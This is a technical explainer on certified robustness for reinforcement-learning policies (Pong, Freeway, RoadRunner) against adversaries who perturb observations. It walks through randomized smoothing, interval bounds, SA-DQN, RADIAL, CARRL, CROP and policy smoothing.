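# What robustness certificates for learned policies guarantee against adaptive adversaries

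## What a robustness certificate states and what makes an adversary adaptive

A robustness certificate is a proof that a learned policy keeps a stated property whatever an attacker does within stated limits. A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, picks actions from what it observes. In this field the policy is nearly always a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Interest in such proofs grew after 2017, when researchers showed that tiny changes to a trained policy's input could ruin its play. The proof techniques came mostly from image classification and need rethinking for policies, because an agent acts many times in a row and an attacker can watch what happens and adjust.

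### A policy that plays Pong

Much of the literature uses Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, for experiments. In the Farama Foundation's *Pong*, a standard software version, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, and picks one of six actions. The reward is +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. An episode is one complete game, and its total reward lies between −21 and +21.

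*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) showed that a network could learn such games from raw pixels, and introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. A DQN estimates a Q-value for each available action, which is the total future reward to expect after taking that action, and the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. The input is usually the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, and each frame is shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels.

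The standard mathematical model of sequential decision-making is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for the next state, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A good policy $\pi$ makes the expected sum $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$ large, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

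An agent's observation of a game can differ from the game's true state, and most attacks exploit that difference. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models an adversary as a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$. The agent chooses its action based on $\nu(s)$, but the game's next state depends on $s$ and that action. The attacker therefore never moves the ball directly, and does damage only through the agent's own wrong moves. This damage accumulates, because a paddle in the wrong place affects every frame until the point is over, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect how it labels the next.

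### The attacks of 2017

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to attack finished policies in this way. They took agents for four Atari games, trained with three different algorithms, and applied the fast gradient sign method, a cheap attack already familiar from image classifiers. The attacker works out, for each pixel, which direction of change makes the agent's preferred action look worse, and then moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction:

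$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $J$ measures how far the network's output departs from its preferred action, and $\eta$ is the resulting perturbation. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut performance by half or more in many cases. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the attacked frame in that format would make it identical to the clean one. The networks were fragile, but an attacker using so small a change would have to alter the numbers fed to the network directly, because changing the screen would not work.

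Huang and colleagues also varied how they measured the size of a perturbation, a choice that every later certificate has to make too. The usual measures are the $\ell_p$ norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of their absolute sizes. The norm determines which changes an attacker can make. Four frames of 84 by 84 pixels make 28,224 numbers, and changing each by 0.001 gives an $\ell_1$ total of about 28. An attacker limited only by that total can instead turn 28 pixels from black to white and leave the rest almost unchanged. In Pong, the best $\ell_1$ attack did something similar by painting a fake ball below the real one. For a given $\epsilon$, the $\ell_1$ attacks did the most harm.

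Perturbations computed on a different network trained for the same game still worked, though less well, so the attacker did not need the target network. In five Atari games, the timed attack in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) did as much damage as an attack on every frame while perturbing a quarter as many frames.

### Four questions for any certificate

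A certificate against attacks like these has the form "for every attack in this set, this property holds". To judge how useful this guarantee is, a reader needs answers to four questions.

1. What does the proof bound? It could be a single action (the paddle still moves up), the total reward of an episode (the agent still wins at least a certain share of its rounds) or a safety condition (a car never leaves its lane). If no attack can change any action, then no attack can change the total either. The converse fails, because a Pong agent can twitch the wrong way while the ball is flying off and lose nothing.

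2. Against which attacks? The answer has to give the norm, the size, and whether the limit applies to each frame or to the whole episode. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a budget $B$ for the episode: if $\epsilon_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, the attacker must keep $\sqrt{\sum_t \|\epsilon_t\|_2^2} \le B$, and may spread that over the frames at will. They also let the attacker alter each frame only once, when it arrives, on the grounds that corrupting the agent's memory is a different and stronger ability.

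3. In which environment? The main Pong certificate of Kumar and colleagues covers a shortened game that ends at the first goal, typically after about 100 steps, and they report that their guarantees do not scale to the full game. A Pong with a faster ball would be a different environment again, and would need either its own proof or one that covers a range of transition probabilities, as in the theory of robust MDPs.

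4. With what statistical confidence? Some proofs are deterministic. Others rest on sampling and carry a chance of error. The certified rewards of Kumar and colleagues, for instance, are 95% confidence bounds from 10,000 episodes.

### Adversaries that react to the game

The answer to the second question also depends on what the attacker may see before choosing each perturbation. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) exactly defines classes of adversaries that manipulate the environment's transitions, and these classes carry over to adversaries that manipulate observations.

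The most constrained adversary fixes its whole attack before the game starts. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Marchal, and colleagues, 2021) describes such an attacker, which computes one perturbation offline from a recording of a single episode and then adds it to every frame, regardless of what the frame shows. Although this attacker cannot react to the game, such perturbations could wipe out an undefended agent's entire performance without changing any pixel by more than 0.01.

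A stationary adversary applies the same rule to the current state at every time step, so the same state always gets the same perturbation. Zhang and colleagues assume a stationary adversary. They note that many published attacks fit this assumption because those attacks depend only on the current input and a frozen network, and they leave non-stationary adversaries to future work.

One step up, the rule may also change with the clock. Wang and colleagues call this a Markov adversary: it uses the current state and the time, and ignores how the game got there. (A script written in advance that differs from frame to frame belongs in this class too, as the special case that uses only the clock.)

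The least restricted adversary is history-dependent. Its next move may depend on all earlier states and actions, and on any random noise the defender added to earlier frames. This is the sense of "adaptive" that matters for sequential decisions, and the adversary Kumar and colleagues aimed to cover.

The extra freedom does not always help the attacker. If the limit applies to each frame separately and the policy reads only the current state, the attacker's problem is an MDP. By the standard theory of discounted MDPs, some stationary attack then does as well as any history-dependent one. An episode budget changes this, because the best move depends on how much budget is left. A sensible attacker saves it for the moments when the ball is close to the paddle. If the game and the agent were fully deterministic, an attacker who knew both would gain nothing by watching, because it could compute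 the whole episode beforehand.

### Attacks designed against a known defence

The wider literature on adversarial examples usually uses "adaptive" in a different sense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model. This definition does not require the attack to react while the policy runs. Tekgul and Marchal's fixed perturbation, for example, is computed with full knowledge of the victim's network but does not change in response to the game. An attacker who responds to every frame, on the other hand, may not know what defence is in place. "Defence-aware" is therefore a clearer name for an attack built on knowledge of the defence.

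Defences without proofs have a poor record against attacks designed with the defence in mind. Athalye and colleagues examined nine from a single 2018 conference and found that seven worked largely by making gradients useless to the attacker, which makes harmful inputs harder to find but doesn't remove them. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One of the defences randomly resized and padded each image, and its creators had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over those choices, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defences, whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

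A valid proof ends this cycle of attacks and defences within its threat model because the theorem covers every perturbation the model allows. An attacker who has the weights, the source code and the proof itself can choose better among those perturbations, but the guarantee still holds for whichever one they choose. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, motivate certification as a way to interrupt the repeated game between attackers and defenders.

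The theorem implies nothing about a perturbation even slightly larger than the limit. Shifting the whole Pong screen sideways by one pixel would hardly bother a human player, but it changes the brightness along every edge, and those changes can add up to more than the limit allows. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that the usual $\ell_p$ threat models are unlikely to cover rotations and translations. The guarantee also doesn't cover an adversarial policy, which is an opponent that wins through the odd way it moves its own paddle.

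A proof may not cover an attacker who reacts to the game. Some theorems hold for every fixed sequence of perturbations, and others hold for every rule that generates the sequence as the game unfolds. When chance is involved, the second kind is stronger, and only it covers a history-dependent adversary.

### Randomized smoothing

Many certificates for policies build on randomized smoothing, a method for classifiers. Earlier papers proposed the method with looser guarantees, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

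Take any classifier $f$ and an image $x$. Make many copies of $x$, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, and let $f$ label them all. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most probable label. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of that label, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other. Then no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

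$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer of $g$. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and $R$ is the certified radius.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and $f$ labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "cat". Then $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and $R$ is 0.64. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, this radius covers a change of about 163 to one pixel, or about 5 to each of a thousand pixels.

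The proof considers the worst possible $f$. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, but the shifted cloud still overlaps the old one. Among all classifiers that say "cat" on 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses the most "cat" votes under the shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its share of "cat" votes falls to $\Phi(1.28 - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which is 61% for a perturbation of size 0.5 and reaches 50%, where the vote can flip, at 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about the internals of $f$, so it works for very large networks. The bound is also tight, because for any perturbation larger than $R$, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer.

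Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies per image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about $4\sigma$, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for radius 0.5 was both correct and certified on 49% of test images, and had an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For radius 3 the figures were 12% and 44%. The guarantee applies to $g$, the vote over noisy copies, but not to $f$ run alone without the noise.

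A classifier has no next frame, so this theorem does not need to account for the environment. Researchers who extend the idea to policies, or who start from control theory or game theory, disagree about what to prove: that each action stays the same, that the total reward stays high, that the policy still works when the environment's dynamics change, or that it performs well against an opponent who is also a player in the game. Sceptics such as Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates of this kind do not yet amount to security. The disputes are about whether real attackers stay inside the certified set, whether the deployed system is the one the proof describes, and whether any of these methods can be applied to agents built on language models.

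## The view that each action should be proved stable

On this view, a certificate should guarantee each of the agent's actions. Suppose that, for every frame of a game of Pong, no permitted change to the frame would make the agent choose a different action. On the first frame, the paddle moves as it would have without an attack. The game therefore reaches the same position on the second frame, where the paddle again moves the same way, and so on to the end of the game. The final score is the same however the attacker adapts. The argument doesn't depend on how the ball moves. It also holds when the game involves chance, as long as the proof covers every state that the agent could reach without an attack.

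An agent can check this condition while it plays. It receives only the altered frame, but if the attacker can change a frame by at most $\epsilon$, the true frame lies within $\epsilon$ of the altered one. So if the policy picks the same action for every frame within that distance of the altered one, it would also pick that action for the true frame.

### Bounds on a network's outputs

Proving an action stable requires working out how far the network's outputs can move when its input moves. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that finding the exact range is NP-complete, which makes it too slow for many robots that must act in real time. Practical methods therefore compute a wider range that is certain to contain the exact one.

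Interval bound propagation is the simplest of these methods. A pixel of brightness 0.5 under an $\epsilon$ of 0.004 becomes the interval from 0.496 to 0.504. Each neuron in the first layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs. The lowest possible sum uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight, and the highest possible sum does the reverse. The ReLU, the usual activation function, then replaces any negative endpoint with zero. Repeating this layer by layer gives an interval for each action's Q-value. If the bottom of the interval for "up" lies above the top of every other interval, the agent moves up however the attacker changes the pixels within $\epsilon$.

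The intervals can be much too wide, because the method doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs. For example, if an input $x$ is between −0.1 and 0.1 and two neurons both compute $x+1$, an output that subtracts one from the other is always 0, but the computed interval is −0.2 to 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues could not certify any action of standard DQNs in four Atari games at an $\epsilon$ of 1/255, which lets each pixel change by up to one step of 8-bit brightness. Loose bounds were only part of the reason, since actual attacks of that size lowered the Pong agent's score from 21 to −21.

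### Training for stability

Researchers therefore train networks to have actions that are easier to certify. Zhang and colleagues, who call their version of the decision problem a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), add a penalty to the DQN's training objective:

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}$$

Here $B(s)$ is the perturbation set around the true state $s$, $a^*$ is the action the network scores highest at $s$, and $c$ is a small margin. The penalty is large when another action scores higher than $a^*$ for some observation in $B(s)$, and it stops falling once $a^*$ leads every other action by at least $c$ throughout $B(s)$.

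Training requires the worst observation $\hat s$, which Zhang and colleagues handled in two ways. A gradient search finds a bad observation, though perhaps not the worst. A convex relaxation, from the same family as interval propagation, gives an upper limit on the penalty. Both versions of the agent, SA-DQN, kept a perfect 21 in Pong under attack. However, Zhang and colleagues could certify every action of the agent trained with the relaxation and none of the actions of the agent trained with the gradient search. An attacker may still be unable to change an action that has no certificate.

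Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, penalise instability only where it would cost something. Their method, RADIAL, uses interval bound propagation to find a lower limit $\underline{Q}$ and an upper limit $\overline{Q}$ for each action. If $a$ is the action taken, each rival action $y$ adds

$$\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)\cdot\max\big(0,\,\overline{Q}(s,y)-\underline{Q}(s,a)+\eta\big)$$

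to the training loss. The first factor measures how much worse $y$ is on the clean observation. The second measures how far the two intervals overlap, with a margin $\eta$. Two actions of nearly equal value may overlap almost freely, because switching between them does little harm.

Some papers call this kind of training a "certified defense". Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term as misleading because the training provides no certificates on unseen data, so each new state still needs its own check.

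### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

An image classifier can leave a doubtful photograph unlabelled, but a robot in a crowd has to move or stand still even if neither action can be proved stable. Everett and colleagues designed CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL) for this problem. CARRL works on top of a trained DQN. It computes a guaranteed lower bound on each action's Q-value over every possible true state, and takes the action with the highest lower bound. To compute these bounds, it passes intervals through the network and also confines each uncertain neuron between two straight lines, which keeps some of the dependence between neurons that intervals alone lose. The maximum input error $\epsilon$ can differ between inputs, because an error of 0.1 in position is not comparable to one of 0.1 in speed.

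Suppose the Q-value of turning left lies somewhere between 2 and 10, and that of going straight between 5 and 7. On the altered observation an ordinary DQN might compute 8 and 6 and turn left. CARRL goes straight, because 5 is a better guarantee than 2. It also gives a certificate of how much this choice could cost compared with $a^{**}$, the best action for the true state $s_0$:

$$Q(s_0,a^{**})-Q(s_0,a_{\text{CARRL}})\ \le\ \max_a \overline{Q}(a)-\underline{Q}(a_{\text{CARRL}})$$

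In the example, the limit is 10 − 5 = 5. CARRL therefore does not require the action to be stable, and its certificate still gives a limit when the intervals overlap.

The weakness of the certificate is that it relies on the network's own Q-values, which Everett and colleagues assume training has made optimal. If the Q-value for a collision course is too high, the certificate has the same error.

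CARRL is fast on small problems. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the team's first paper on the method, reports about 20 milliseconds per decision for a collision-avoidance network with two layers of 64 units and 11 actions, compared with about 1 millisecond for a plain forward pass.

### Bounding the loss of value

Many policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the observation. An attacker then shifts the probabilities, and the natural measure of stability is the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of actions. If an attack changes a policy from 90% "up" and 10% "down" to 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues proved that it limits the damage:

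$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

$$\alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

$V_\pi$ is the expected discounted reward without an attack, and $\tilde V_\pi$ is the same quantity under the worst stationary adversary. Because the limit applies to each frame separately, assuming a stationary adversary loses little generality here.

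With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, however, the constant $\alpha$ is about 19,800, while the most an agent could lose is 100. The bound is therefore vacuous unless the attacker can move the action probabilities by no more than about half a percentage point in every state, including states the agent never visits. For a deterministic policy the distance is always 0 or 1, so the theorem is informative only if the attacker can't change the action in any state, in which case it guarantees no loss. The theorem was mainly useful as a reason for the training penalty.

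### Smoothing the Q-values

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, adapt randomized smoothing to Q-values, which avoids having to trace bounds through the network. Instead of counting votes over noisy copies of the input, their algorithm CROP-LoAct averages each action's Q-value over the copies and takes the action with the highest average. These averages are not probabilities, so the algorithm clips the Q-values to a range from $V_{\min}$ to $V_{\max}$ and rescales that range to run from 0 to 1. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the rescaled averages of the best and second-best actions, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

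$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

can change the action.

With $q_1=0.8$, $q_2=0.5$ and a noise level of $\sigma=0.1$, the two inverse values are 0.842 and 0, and the radius is 0.042. That allows a change of about 11 steps out of 255 to a single pixel, or about a sixteenth of a step to each of the 28,224 numbers in a four-frame input if the change is spread evenly.

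Sampling error shrinks the radius further. With 10,000 copies and a 5% error allowance, each average has a margin of error of 0.012, which reduces the radius in the example to about 0.038. If the averages for the two best actions differ by less than about 0.025, the algorithm cannot certify the choice at all. This may matter less in Pong, where Wu and colleagues found that the radius stays low just after the ball starts moving towards the opponent, when the agent's moves hardly matter, and rises quickly as the ball comes back.

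More noise makes the averages vary less with the input, but it brings the values of different actions closer together. The method is also far too slow to play Pong live, since using 10,000 copies took between 2 and 9 seconds per decision on the team's hardware.

### Stable actions and good actions

A stable action can still be a bad one. The easiest way to make a policy immune to false observations is to have it ignore its observations. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which the attacker can disguise any state as any other. The policy that is best without an attack earns 100, but it earns 0 under attack. A policy that chooses its actions by coin toss earns 50 either way. Its certificate is perfect, even though it earns only half the reward available without an attack.

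Trained agents show milder forms of the same gap. Oikarinen and colleagues measured the share of certified actions at an $\epsilon$ of 1/255, along with three scores. For one of these, the greedy worst-case reward, they listed every action the interval bounds could not rule out at each step and made the agent take the one with the lowest Q-value.

| Game | Agent | Actions certified | Score without attack | Score under gradient attack | Greedy worst-case reward |
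|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 89.4% | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 99.8% | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.3 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 60.2% | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 99.4% | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 |

In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, SA-DQN has a certificate for every action but scores lower than RADIAL-DQN, and lower than a standard DQN does without an attack (33.9). In Pong, about a tenth of RADIAL-DQN's actions lack a certificate, but this appears to have no effect.

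RoadRunner is the hardest case to interpret. SA-DQN loses little reward under the gradient attack, yet its greedy worst-case reward is zero. The zero does not prove that a ruinous attack exists, because the bounds may include actions that no permitted perturbation can trigger. A high greedy score does not prove safety either. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the greedy test with an exhaustive search on short stretches of Freeway. The two matched at three perturbation sizes, but at two others the greedy test overestimated the worst-case reward in 3 episodes out of 40.

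The argument that stable actions leave the score unchanged fails if even one frame is uncertified. If the attacker changes the action at that frame, the game may enter positions that never came up in the undisturbed run and that nobody has checked. A certification rate of 99% therefore puts no limit on the loss. CROP-LoAct takes the action with the highest average whether or not that action has a certificate. CARRL at least limits the loss at an uncertified step. If its Q-values were optimal, adding up the discounted limits for all the steps would bound the loss over an episode, but in practice the Q-values are estimates.

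### Searching every game the attacker could cause

A second algorithm from Wu and colleagues, CROP-LoRE, traces what can happen after every uncertified step. It starts by applying the radius formula with the second-best action replaced in turn by the third-best, the fourth-best and so on. This gives, for each action, the perturbation size below which the attacker cannot make the policy take that action.

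The search begins by playing a single game with no attack. It then raises $\epsilon$ to the next size at which some alternative action becomes possible, takes that action, and plays on, branching again wherever the attacker has a choice. Once it has explored every branch at that $\epsilon$, the certified reward is the lowest total reward among them. This minimum covers history-dependent adversaries because, whatever an attacker remembers, its next move leads down a branch the search has already explored.

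The guarantee covers only one given initial state and requires a deterministic environment, since otherwise the same action could lead to different states. (The Atari version in the experiments is deterministic once the random seed is fixed.) The algorithm must also be able to return to an earlier point and try another action, which is possible in a simulator but not on a road. In the worst case, the number of games to search grows exponentially with the number of steps. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps make about a million games. Wu and colleagues discard branches that cannot lower the minimum and reuse results for repeated states, but some searches still took four or five days.

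Sampling error also builds up over the search. If the estimate at each state may be wrong with probability $\alpha$, and the attacker can affect $N$ of the explored states, then the confidence in the whole result is $(1-\alpha)^N$. The experiments used $\alpha=0.05$, which gives a confidence of 36% for $N=20$ and 0.6% for $N=100$. Wu and colleagues reply that attackers can usually perturb only a few steps, so $N$ is small in practice. That reply is hard to reconcile with their threat model, in which the adversary perturbs every state.

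A smaller $\alpha$ would be a better answer. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, confidence would still be roughly 99% across 10,000 attackable states. The margin on each average would grow from 0.012 to 0.026, but the radius in the earlier example would fall only from 0.038 to 0.034. The flaw is in the published settings and does not undermine the method.

### Results on Freeway and Pong

Wu and colleagues tested nine methods across four environments. Their main comparison, on Freeway and Pong, covers six: standard training, training with random noise, training on attacked frames, the two versions of SA-DQN, and RADIAL. They tested CARRL only on two smaller tasks, balancing a pole and driving on a simulated highway. They consider it suitable only for low-dimensional inputs, although Everett and colleagues report gains on Pong. In the single-action tests, they averaged results over 10 episodes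 of 500 steps, with 10,000 noisy copies per step and noise levels from 0.001 to 4.0.

On Freeway, RADIAL had the largest certified radius at noise levels up to 1.0, where its radius reached 1.6. The SA-DQN agents overtook it at heavier noise, with radii above 2.0. The first three methods on the list had low radii at every noise level. On Pong, the SA-DQN trained with the convex relaxation did best. Nearly all the methods needed noise of only 0.01 to 0.03 on Pong. More noise helped on Freeway because the stronger agents could still play well with it.

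The searches for the lowest total reward covered 200 steps. On Freeway, RADIAL was guaranteed to make at least two crossings with a perturbation of up to 1.2 on every frame, which is slightly more than turning one pixel from black to white. On Pong, the search gave a non-zero guarantee only for small perturbations. To speed up the Pong search, the team had removed the penalty for losing a ball. (The paper names Freeway here, but only Pong has a ball.) Under that rule, a guarantee of one point means the agent wins at least one rally, but does not limit how many it loses.

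Wu and colleagues compared these guarantees with the agents' scores under a gradient attack. For the stronger agents, the two were equal over a wide range of perturbation sizes, so nobody can improve the bound at those sizes. Where a gap remains, either the bound is loose or the attack is weak.

### Newer training and stronger tests

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) use the same output bounds to estimate an agent's total reward under attack. They object that SA-MDP and RADIAL train for robustness one state at a time and ignore how errors accumulate. Their method, Advis, uses the bounds to approximate how likely each action would be under the worst perturbation. It then averages the rewards from games the agent has already played, giving more weight to games that a worst-case policy would play more often. Training on this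 estimate needs no extra games and no second network. On simulated robots, Advis held up better under attack than earlier methods. However, the estimate is not a certificate, and the evidence that the trained agents are robust comes from testing them with attacks.

Andam and colleagues also made those attacks much harder to withstand. They found that the settings that produce the most damaging learned attacker against one agent often produce a weak one against another, so an agent can look robust only because nobody has tuned an attacker to it. They tried 2,328 attackers on each agent, while earlier papers typically used 30 to 200. Some of the gaps between certified and attacked scores in older experiments may therefore shrink under stronger attacks.

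## The view that the total reward should be proved

A certificate that requires every action to stay the same counts even a Pong agent's harmless twitches as failures. Kumar and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on an episode's total reward. Their method, policy smoothing, needs no access to the network's weights and no model of the game, and its guarantee holds even if the attacker reacts to everything that has happened so far. The bound applies to the actual game reward, whereas CARRL's certificate is only as accurate as the network's Q-values. Policy smoothing also covers policies with continuous actions, such as how hard to press an accelerator, where certificates that compare actions one by one don't work.

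### How policy smoothing works

The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each observation, then acts on the noisy observation as usual. This smoothed policy uses one noisy copy per move, so it plays as fast as an ordinary policy, whereas CROP-LoAct averages the network's output over thousands of noisy copies before each move.

The averaging happens over games instead. Before deployment, the defender plays many complete games with the noise on and no attacker present, and counts how often some good outcome occurs, such as winning the rally or scoring at least 20 points. Let $p$ be the probability of that outcome. If the attacker's perturbations over the episode have a total $\ell_2$ size of at most $B$, then

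$$P(\text{outcome under attack})\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function.

Cohen and colleagues' proof for image classifiers contains the same formula, with the size of a single perturbation in place of $B$. The proof works for any length of input, so an episode can be treated as one long image if the attacker fixes the whole attack in advance. A hundred frames of 84 by 84 pixels, for example, become an input of 705,600 numbers. The proof does not cover an attacker who reacts during the episode, so Kumar and colleagues could not simply reuse it.

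### Why reacting breaks the classifier proof

Kumar and colleagues use a two-step episode to explain the problem. As a numerical example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of a narrow bridge. At each step, it observes a number whose true value is 0 and adds noise with $\sigma=1$. At the first step, it moves right if the noisy number is positive and left if it is negative. At the second step, it moves again in the same direction if the new noisy number is more than 1.645 from 0 in that direction, and otherwise stays put. Two moves in the same direction take it off the edge. Without an attack, the agent survives 95% of the time.

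Suppose an attacker with a budget of $B=1$ decides beforehand to add 1 to the second number. This makes a fall more likely if the agent moved right and less likely if it moved left, and the survival rate drops to 87%. The best attack fixed in advance splits the budget between the two steps and lowers survival to about 85%. An attacker who watches the first move can add 1 after a move to the right and subtract 1 after a move to the left, which lowers survival to 74%.

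The first move revealed the sign of the first noise draw. If each game is a point on a graph, with the first noisy number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical, the games without an attack form a round cloud. A fixed attack shifts the whole cloud in one direction. An attacker who reacts to the first move shifts the right half up and the left half down, which splits the cloud in two. The classifier proof compares a round cloud with a shifted copy of itself, and its worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. That proof doesn't apply here because the two halves shift in different directions.

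The 74% nevertheless equals $\Phi(1.645-1)$, the limit given by the classifier formula, so an attacker who reacts on the bridge does exactly as much damage as the formula allows. Kumar and colleagues proved that no attacker within the budget can do more damage than this formula allows in any game.

### The repaired proof

The proof first shows that attackers gain no advantage by choosing their perturbations partly at random. Such an attacker is a mixture of deterministic attackers, so it can't do more harm than the most harmful of them. Kumar and colleagues go through the steps of the episode and replace each random choice with the perturbation that does the most harm given the history. The resulting deterministic attacker is at least as strong as the original. It still reacts to what happens in the episode, but always responds to the same history in the same way.

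The next tool is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, from the theory of statistical tests. Let $\mu_X$ be the probability density of a complete record of the episode (states, actions, observations and noise) without an attack, and $\mu_Y$ the density of the same record under attack. According to the lemma, of all the outcomes that have probability $p$ without an attack, the one whose probability falls furthest under attack is the set of records $z$ for which $\mu_Y(z)\le q\,\mu_X(z)$, where the constant $q$ is chosen so that the set has probability $p$ without an attack. This set has a flat boundary for the two isotropic Gaussians in the classifier proof, but it can have a very complicated shape when the attacker reacts during the episode.

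The ratio of the two densities turns out to be simple, however:

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\big(2\,\eta_i\cdot\epsilon_i-\|\epsilon_i\|_2^2\big)\Big)$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the perturbation at step $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the total offset that the agent sees, noise plus perturbation. The game's transition probabilities cancel out because a given history leads to the same chances for the next state whether an offset came from the noise or from the attacker. So the theorem needs no model of the game, and the game does not have to be an MDP.

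Kumar and colleagues then show that the attacker's timing makes no difference to the worst case. They let the attacker spend any leftover budget on the last frame, which can only lower the worst-case probability. Once the history up to the second-last perturbation is fixed, the last two perturbations amount to an ordinary shift of a Gaussian distribution, and the worst-case probability depends only on the length of that shift. The attacker can therefore put the combined length into the earlier frame and leave the later one unperturbed without changing the worst case. (Sizes of 3 and 4 combine to 5, because the squares add.) Repeating this step backwards through the frames moves the whole budget to the first one.

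The attacker who remains at the end, which the paper calls the structured adversary, adds $B$ to one number in the first observation and then does nothing, regardless of what happens. The worst outcome for the defender is one that occurs whenever the offset to that number is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Shifting the offset by $B$ lowers the probability of this outcome to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma)$, which is the bound in the theorem.

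The structured adversary would be weak in real Pong, since changing one pixel in the first frame hardly matters. It is included because it attains the worst case over all possible games. The guarantee against attackers who react is therefore as strong as the guarantee against those who don't. Reacting can still help an attacker in a particular game, as it did in the bridge example, but the classifier formula already allows for that much damage.

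### Noise, episode length and pixels

An agent that wins 95% of its games with the noise on is guaranteed to win at least 74% against a budget of $B=\sigma$, 36% at $2\sigma$, and 9% at $3\sigma$. For a given win rate under noise, the guarantee depends only on the ratio of budget to noise. Doubling the noise would therefore double the budget that the agent can withstand, provided that it still won 95% of its games at the higher noise level.

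Better play strengthens the guarantee only up to a point. If an agent wins all of 10,000 test games, the defender can conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.9997, but the guarantee still drops below 50% at about $3.4\sigma$.

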